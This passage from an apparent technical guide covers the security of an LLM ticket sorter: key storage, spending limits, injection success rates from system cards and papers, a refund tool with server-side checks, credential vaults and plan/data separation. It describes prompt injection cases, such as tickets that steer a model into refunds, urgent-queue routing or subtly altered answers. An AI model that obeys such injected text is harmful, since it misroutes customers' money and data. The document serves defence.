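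A hosted service lets support staff improve a prompt without waiting for a programmer, but a mistake can reach customers within minutes. Firebase lets developers lock templates in use, but it describes the lock as protection against accidental edits, because anyone with the right permission can unlock them. It also recommends putting a version number in each template's ID, but its monitoring tool doesn't yet record which template a request used, so it may be hard to tell which version produced a bad answer.

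The service can also close. OpenAI's prompt service let developers compare versions and restore old ones, but according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers got just under six months' notice to move their prompts into code before the planned shutdown.

A source file seems the best place for the ticket sorter's prompt. The prompt is short, changing the queues probably requires changing the code anyway, and a mistake could wake the on-call engineer. A company whose support staff revise long prompts every day might reasonably prefer a hosted service, provided a second person approves each change.

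### Keys belong in a secrets manager

None of those three places is suitable for an API key, because colleagues need access to them to read, compare and restore prompts, while only the server needs the key. Git, the usual version control system for code, keeps old versions of files, so a key deleted from a file remains in the history and in every copy of the repository.

A secrets manager encrypts keys, restricts who can read them and records each access. The server can load the key when it starts, and the company can replace the key without changing the code. A file of environment variables on a programmer's laptop is a weaker substitute. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* tells developers to exclude such files from the repository and to prefer encrypted storage in the cloud.

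Some servers don't need a long-lived key. With workload identity federation, the server proves its identity through a trusted provider and receives a short-lived access token. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends this where possible. OpenAI can also restrict access to a list of network addresses, so someone who copied the ticket sorter's key couldn't use it from elsewhere. The restriction wouldn't stop anyone from abusing an open proxy, because requests sent through the proxy come from the company's own server.

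Secret scanning looks for keys in places where they shouldn't be. GitHub scans public repositories for Claude keys and reports any it finds to Anthropic, which deactivates them automatically. The developer still has to scan private repositories, and also the finished app, since a build tool can copy a key into it from outside the source code.

If a key leaks, its scope determines what a thief can reach. OpenAI's *Production best practices* recommends giving each application its own service account instead of using an employee's key. It also suggests separate projects for testing and production, each with its own limits. An administrator can forbid certain types of key, but the restriction applies only to new keys, so someone has to find and remove the old ones.

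Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, and Anthropic gives every 90 days as an example. The developer creates a new key, switches the application to it, checks that it works and then revokes the old one. A key stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle would still work for 45 days on average, but the Mexican team lost more than $82,000 in about two days. Rotation therefore mainly protects against misuse of old keys that everyone has forgotten.

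A spending limit works better against a fast theft, if it stops requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a notification, from hard limits, which block requests with a 429 error. Hard limits take a little time to take effect, so spending can slightly exceed them. Developers with older projects should check which kind they have. In the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a developer reports setting a $1 budget for a test project and still being able to make calls after exceeding it.

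Once spending reaches a hard limit, honest customers are also blocked until the company raises the limit or the next month begins. The ticket sorter should have its own project limit, so that abuse of the sorter doesn't shut down the company's other applications. It also needs a fallback, such as sending unsorted tickets to staff. Companies that prepay should check whether their account automatically buys more credit, because if it does, a thief may be able to spend far more than the current balance.

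### Apps without a server

Developers of small apps often ask whether they can avoid running a server. In another forum thread, *Any safe way to have a client-side app talk to OpenAI API*, respondents say that the developer needs at least a simple proxy to forward requests. One recommends services that provide a proxy, including one he or she built. Such a service saves work, but the developer has to trust it with the key and still has to decide which requests it should accept.

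Users can instead supply their own API keys, so that anyone who changes the prompt spends their own money, not the developer's. This can work for tools aimed at programmers, but customers reporting a wrong address won't open an account with a model provider first. Using customers' keys also moves the risk to them. Anthropic warns that anyone who gives a key to a third-party tool gives its developer access to their account. A user who accepts that should create a separate key for the tool, with a low spending limit if the provider allows one.

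An on-device model needs no API key and costs the developer nothing per request, and the ticket can stay on the phone. But the prompt must also be on the phone, where the customer can read and change it. Injection is still possible, for example through a web page that the app asks the model to summarise.

Many phones can't run a suitable model, so some apps use one in the cloud when necessary. Firebase has offered this for web apps in Chrome since October 2025 and added an experimental Android version in April 2026. The cloud requests still need attestation and quotas. Server prompt templates don't support combining on-device and cloud models, and template-only mode blocks requests that don't use a template. A developer who wants to use both through Firebase therefore has to put the prompt in the app and leave template-only mode off.

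Providers' advice on putting credentials in browsers depends on what the credential can do. OpenAI forbids ordinary API keys in browsers but designed its client secrets to be sent to them. Firebase AI Logic puts a Firebase key in the web page, but that key only identifies the project and doesn't authorise calls. Firebase recommends restricting the key to the company's website and to the services the app needs. The service restriction would also have prevented an old map key from working with Gemini. The website restriction doesn't replace attestation, because a script can imitate the website's address.

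Letting users see the prompt is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an app rewrites a user's own notes in a more formal style. Its prompt might be two ordinary sentences, and a user who changes them affects only their own notes. Hiding the prompt would protect almost nothing, though the developer would still need quotas if the app used a paid model. The ticket sorter's prompt could be public too, but a customer who changed it could wake the on-call engineer, so the company should still assemble it on the server.

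## Limiting the damage when an injection succeeds

Assembling the request on a server protects the prompt and the key, but the customer's ticket still reaches the model, so the developer has to plan for an injection that succeeds. Published success rates on current models range from well under 1% to more than half, depending on the test.

### Success rates on current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. (Its successor followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The tests used indirect injections against agents. These are the results without Anthropic's injection detectors, which inspect the output of tools before the model acts on it:

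| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Preparation of the attacks | Success per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and computer use | 15 | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% chance |
| Coding | 200 | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Longer training on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios |
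| Computer use through the screen | 200 | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios |

The first coding attacker had practised on earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against Fable 5.1, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to the model. Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. The ticket sorter's customers know more about the deployment than such attackers usually do, because they use the app and see its answers.

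All the successful coding attacks worked on an older model rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system hands a request to the older model when a safety classifier detects a possible cyber or biology risk. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure, though this may overstate its resistance, because the classifiers could have diverted the most aggressive attacks. Either way, the resistance of a developer's application depends on which model answers.

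With the detectors on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that average resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. Resistance to direct injection, the kind a customer would try on the ticket sorter, reached 99.99%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose approach OpenAI also uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. The averages don't measure what happens when someone can keep trying against the same application.

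In the first test in the table, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, from the generation before Gemini 4, was the most resistant model from another company. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 9.2% chance of success against it, compared with between 24% and 53% against most of the other companies' models.

### Many attempts at a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

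1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

OpenAI's figure for indirect injection implies a failure rate of 0.21%, or about 1 in 480. At that rate, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts and an 88% chance within 1,000. The attacker can spread these attempts across many targets. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises them.

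Real attempts aren't independent, though. In the first coding test, 200 independent attempts per scenario, each with a 9.26% chance of success, would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine held. With detectors on, the success rate was 2.05%, and the formula predicts about 39 broken scenarios, but the attacker broke 18. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, where attacks in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% after eight.

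Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successful attacks cluster in them. This makes the average success rate a poor guide to how a developer's own application will hold up. The ticket sorter might resist every attack on the list, or it might have a weakness that lets most of them through.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, which it won't if the attacker learns from failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), adaptive attacks defeated spotlighting and sandwiching. Anthropic cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of known attacks.

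### Attacks that stay close to the task

A model can also pass a test because it rejects the particular outcomes the attackers wanted. Many existing tests try to make a model abandon its task, for example by telling the user to log in at a suspicious website. To check for this weakness, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, added injections that ask for a normal-looking answer with something wrong in it. If the user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., the injection might ask for the same announcement with the time changed to 11.

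They tested seven models on tasks such as answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. Each model faced three injections of each kind per task. The researchers wrote these in advance and didn't adapt them to any model. They also excluded errors that a model made without an injection. The table shows how often at least one of the three injections succeeded for five of the models:

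| Model | Existing tests | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model did worse on both new kinds of injection, even Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection. The models' ranking is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek ran with reasoning off and most of the others ran with it set to low. Three experts checked a sample of the answers meant to be incorrect and agreed that 91.3% of them were, so faulty test items can't explain gaps this large.

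Agents had the same weakness. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.3% for the existing attacks and 32.4% for those asking for an incorrect result. Success was checked differently for the two figures, so the size of the gap is less reliable.

An injection that gets an invoice into the urgent queue is one of these harder cases because "urgent" is a normal answer for the sorter. The company would learn little about its own risk from a model's excellent score on refusing to print an unrelated phrase.

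### A refund tool with checks in ordinary code

If an injection makes the model choose the wrong queue, an engineer loses some sleep. The damage can be worse if the model can spend money. Suppose many customers report that the company charged them twice, and the developer gives the model a tool for refunding the extra payment.

A careless version would let the model choose any account and any amount, and run with the company's full access to its payment service. Whoever controlled the model's output could then send the company's money anywhere. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority acts for someone who lacks it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* and recommend that ordinary software authorise each action, whatever the model writes.

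A narrower tool accepts only the ID of a charge. The server adds the customer's identity, which it takes from the login token it has already checked, and runs these rules:

```
refund(charge, login):
    if charge.customer != login.customer: refuse
    if charge.refunded: refuse
    if the invoice has no other unrefunded payment: refuse
    if charge.amount > 100 dollars: send to billing staff
    otherwise: return the money to the card that paid
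```

Now suppose a customer has paid a $90 annual fee once and writes a ticket that persuades the model to refund it. The model calls the tool with the right ID. The first rule allows the request because the charge belongs to this customer, and the second allows it because nobody has refunded the charge. The third rule blocks it because the billing records contain only one payment for that invoice, and text in the ticket or the system message can't change those records.

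The first rule matters when the model supplies someone else's charge, whether through an injection or by mistake. No rule is needed to stop an attacker from redirecting the money to a different account or raising the amount, because the tool doesn't accept an account or an amount as input. As with quotas, the server should check the rules and record the refund in a single database operation, or two simultaneous requests could refund both payments.

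Running the tool under the customer's identity is therefore necessary but not enough. It stops one customer from acting on another's account, but the company also needs rules about what customers may do with their own accounts, because a customer may be dishonest.

These checks work because the company can write a rule for when a refund is due that doesn't depend on the ticket's text. It has no such rule for the urgent queue, where it uses a model because ordinary code can't tell whether a complaint describes an outage. Code can still limit the harm, for instance by allowing each customer two urgent tickets a night and sending any others to support staff before the engineer is called.

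### Confirmation and validation of output

A person can decide whether to allow actions that no simple rule can settle. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for actions including transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, permission changes and expensive calls.

Who should confirm an action depends on who might be attacking. If a web page has injected an instruction into a customer's session, the customer can spot an action they never requested. But a customer who wrote the injection would approve the refund, so the rules above send large refunds to billing staff.

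The confirmation screen should take its details from the billing records, because an injection that controls the tool call may also control the model's description of it. Small changes can still get through, since someone who approves twenty requests a day could easily miss them. In one of the banking tasks that Gong and colleagues describe, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, and the attacker tries to make it 51.0.

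A second model can approve actions instead. Anthropic's auto mode combines the injection detectors with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, none of the browsing attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5. This protection is useful for actions that are too frequent for a person to check. But even if the 110 scenarios were a fair sample of real use, no successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. The classifier can also misjudge a case, so it can't give the same guarantee as the rule that counts payments.

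The app should validate the model's output with the same caution. The sorter's server already rejects anything except the three queue names, which blocks answers that abandon the task but can't catch a wrong choice of queue. If the sorter becomes a chat, its replies can contain any text, and the app should handle them as it would text from a stranger. It shouldn't run them as code or insert them into database commands. It also shouldn't automatically load images from addresses the model has written, because an address could carry private data to the site's owner.

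### Credentials outside the model's context

The refund tool needs a key for the payment service, and the model should never see it, because a model can repeat anything in its context. Kenney and colleagues trace how a key pasted into a prompt can also spread into the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. An injection then has to extract only one of those copies. A thief with the key could bypass the refund rules, which run on the company's server, by contacting the payment service directly.

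An agent that writes and runs its own code is harder to protect, because its code needs to reach outside services. One solution is to keep the credentials in a vault. The agent names the service it wants, and trusted software outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that service.

In September 2026 Kenney and colleagues tested such a vault, made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code inside the agent's environment and set the expected result of every check in advance. A request to GitHub had to succeed even though the code contained no credential, so that the vault could not seem secure only because nothing worked. The credential also had to be absent from the environment variables and 12 common storage locations. Three websites that send back whatever they receive did not return the credential,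 and OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to the GitHub connection, rejected a request because it had no credential.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. A separate connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this exposed nothing. The evidence is limited because the vault's maker designed the checks, which didn't include redirected requests or a model under injection attack.

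A vault also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. An agent that can't read the payment key can still use it through the vault. In the researchers' own rough scoring, the vault lowered the threat score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The company should therefore give the refund tool a credential that can issue refunds but can't, for example, export card details.

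Credentials can also enter the context by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of plain-language instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace of about 170,000, filtered them for signs of credential handling, ran the remaining ones with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found problems in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), of which 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

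The careless skills contained 1,371 vulnerabilities, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) came from debug logging. A programmer debugging a failed request might add a line that prints the whole request, including its key. In an ordinary program, that text appears on the programmer's screen or in a log. But agent frameworks commonly return a script's printed output to the model, so the key enters the model's context, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it.

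The developer of the refund tool could make the same mistake with an error message. If the payment service rejects a request, the tool should return to the model only the fact that the refund failed. The details should go in a log, and the server should remove any credentials from it.

When a skill leaks a key, the owner has to revoke the key, because deleting it from the skill may leave it in copies elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

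### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Permission checks examine each action after the model has chosen it. A stricter approach stops outside text from influencing the choice. CaMeL, the best-known example, derives the sequence of actions, or control flow, from the user's request. Gong and colleagues summarise it as keeping this trusted control flow apart from untrusted data and restricting where the data may go.

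Suppose a member of the support staff asks an assistant to find the invoice number in a ticket and email that invoice to the customer. A system of this kind would fix the plan before any model read the ticket:

1. Load the ticket.
2. Extract an invoice number from it.
3. Load that invoice.
4. Email it to the address in the customer's account.

A model without tools would perform the second step and return only a number. If the ticket contained a command to send the company's customer list to a stranger, the model might try to comply, but it could not send anything, and its answer would fail the check for an invoice number. The system would also track where each value came from. A rule could then allow an invoice to be sent only to the customer it belongs to, so a ticket that gave another customer's invoice number would produce an error instead of a leak.

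Among related designs, IsolateGPT keeps the contexts of different applications apart, and Progent checks every tool call against written privilege rules. The original ticket sorter already follows the general pattern in a simple form, because its model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only choose one of three labels. The refund tool needed its own checks because it meant that text in a ticket could trigger an action.

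Separation gives a stronger guarantee than training, because an injection can't add a step to the plan even if it completely controls the model that reads the data. But separation doesn't keep the data accurate. An injection can still change the time in a workshop announcement from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. while leaving every step as the user intended. Separation also does little against direct injection. When the customer is the user, the plan comes from the customer's own request, and only rules like those on the refund tool limit what the plan can do.

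The main objection to strict separation is that it rules out useful work. Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as installing a program by following the instructions on its web page, or dealing with whatever has come up in a manager's inbox. Nobody can fully plan such a task in advance. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks that Gong and colleagues used, consists of tasks that require an agent to change its plan as it goes and to follow helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored all outside instructions would be safe from injection on these tasks but would fail many of them.

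A developer can relax the separation by letting untrusted text choose from a short list of approved actions. The assistant could read a customer's email and decide whether to send an invoice, open a ticket or ask a colleague for help. An injection could still cause the wrong choice, so the company has to be able to tolerate each action on the list happening at the wrong moment. Sending customers their own invoices would qualify, and so would the refund tool with its checks. An agent that installs software from web pages can't work from such a short list, so it is safer to run it on a separate machine that holds no customer data or valuable credentials.
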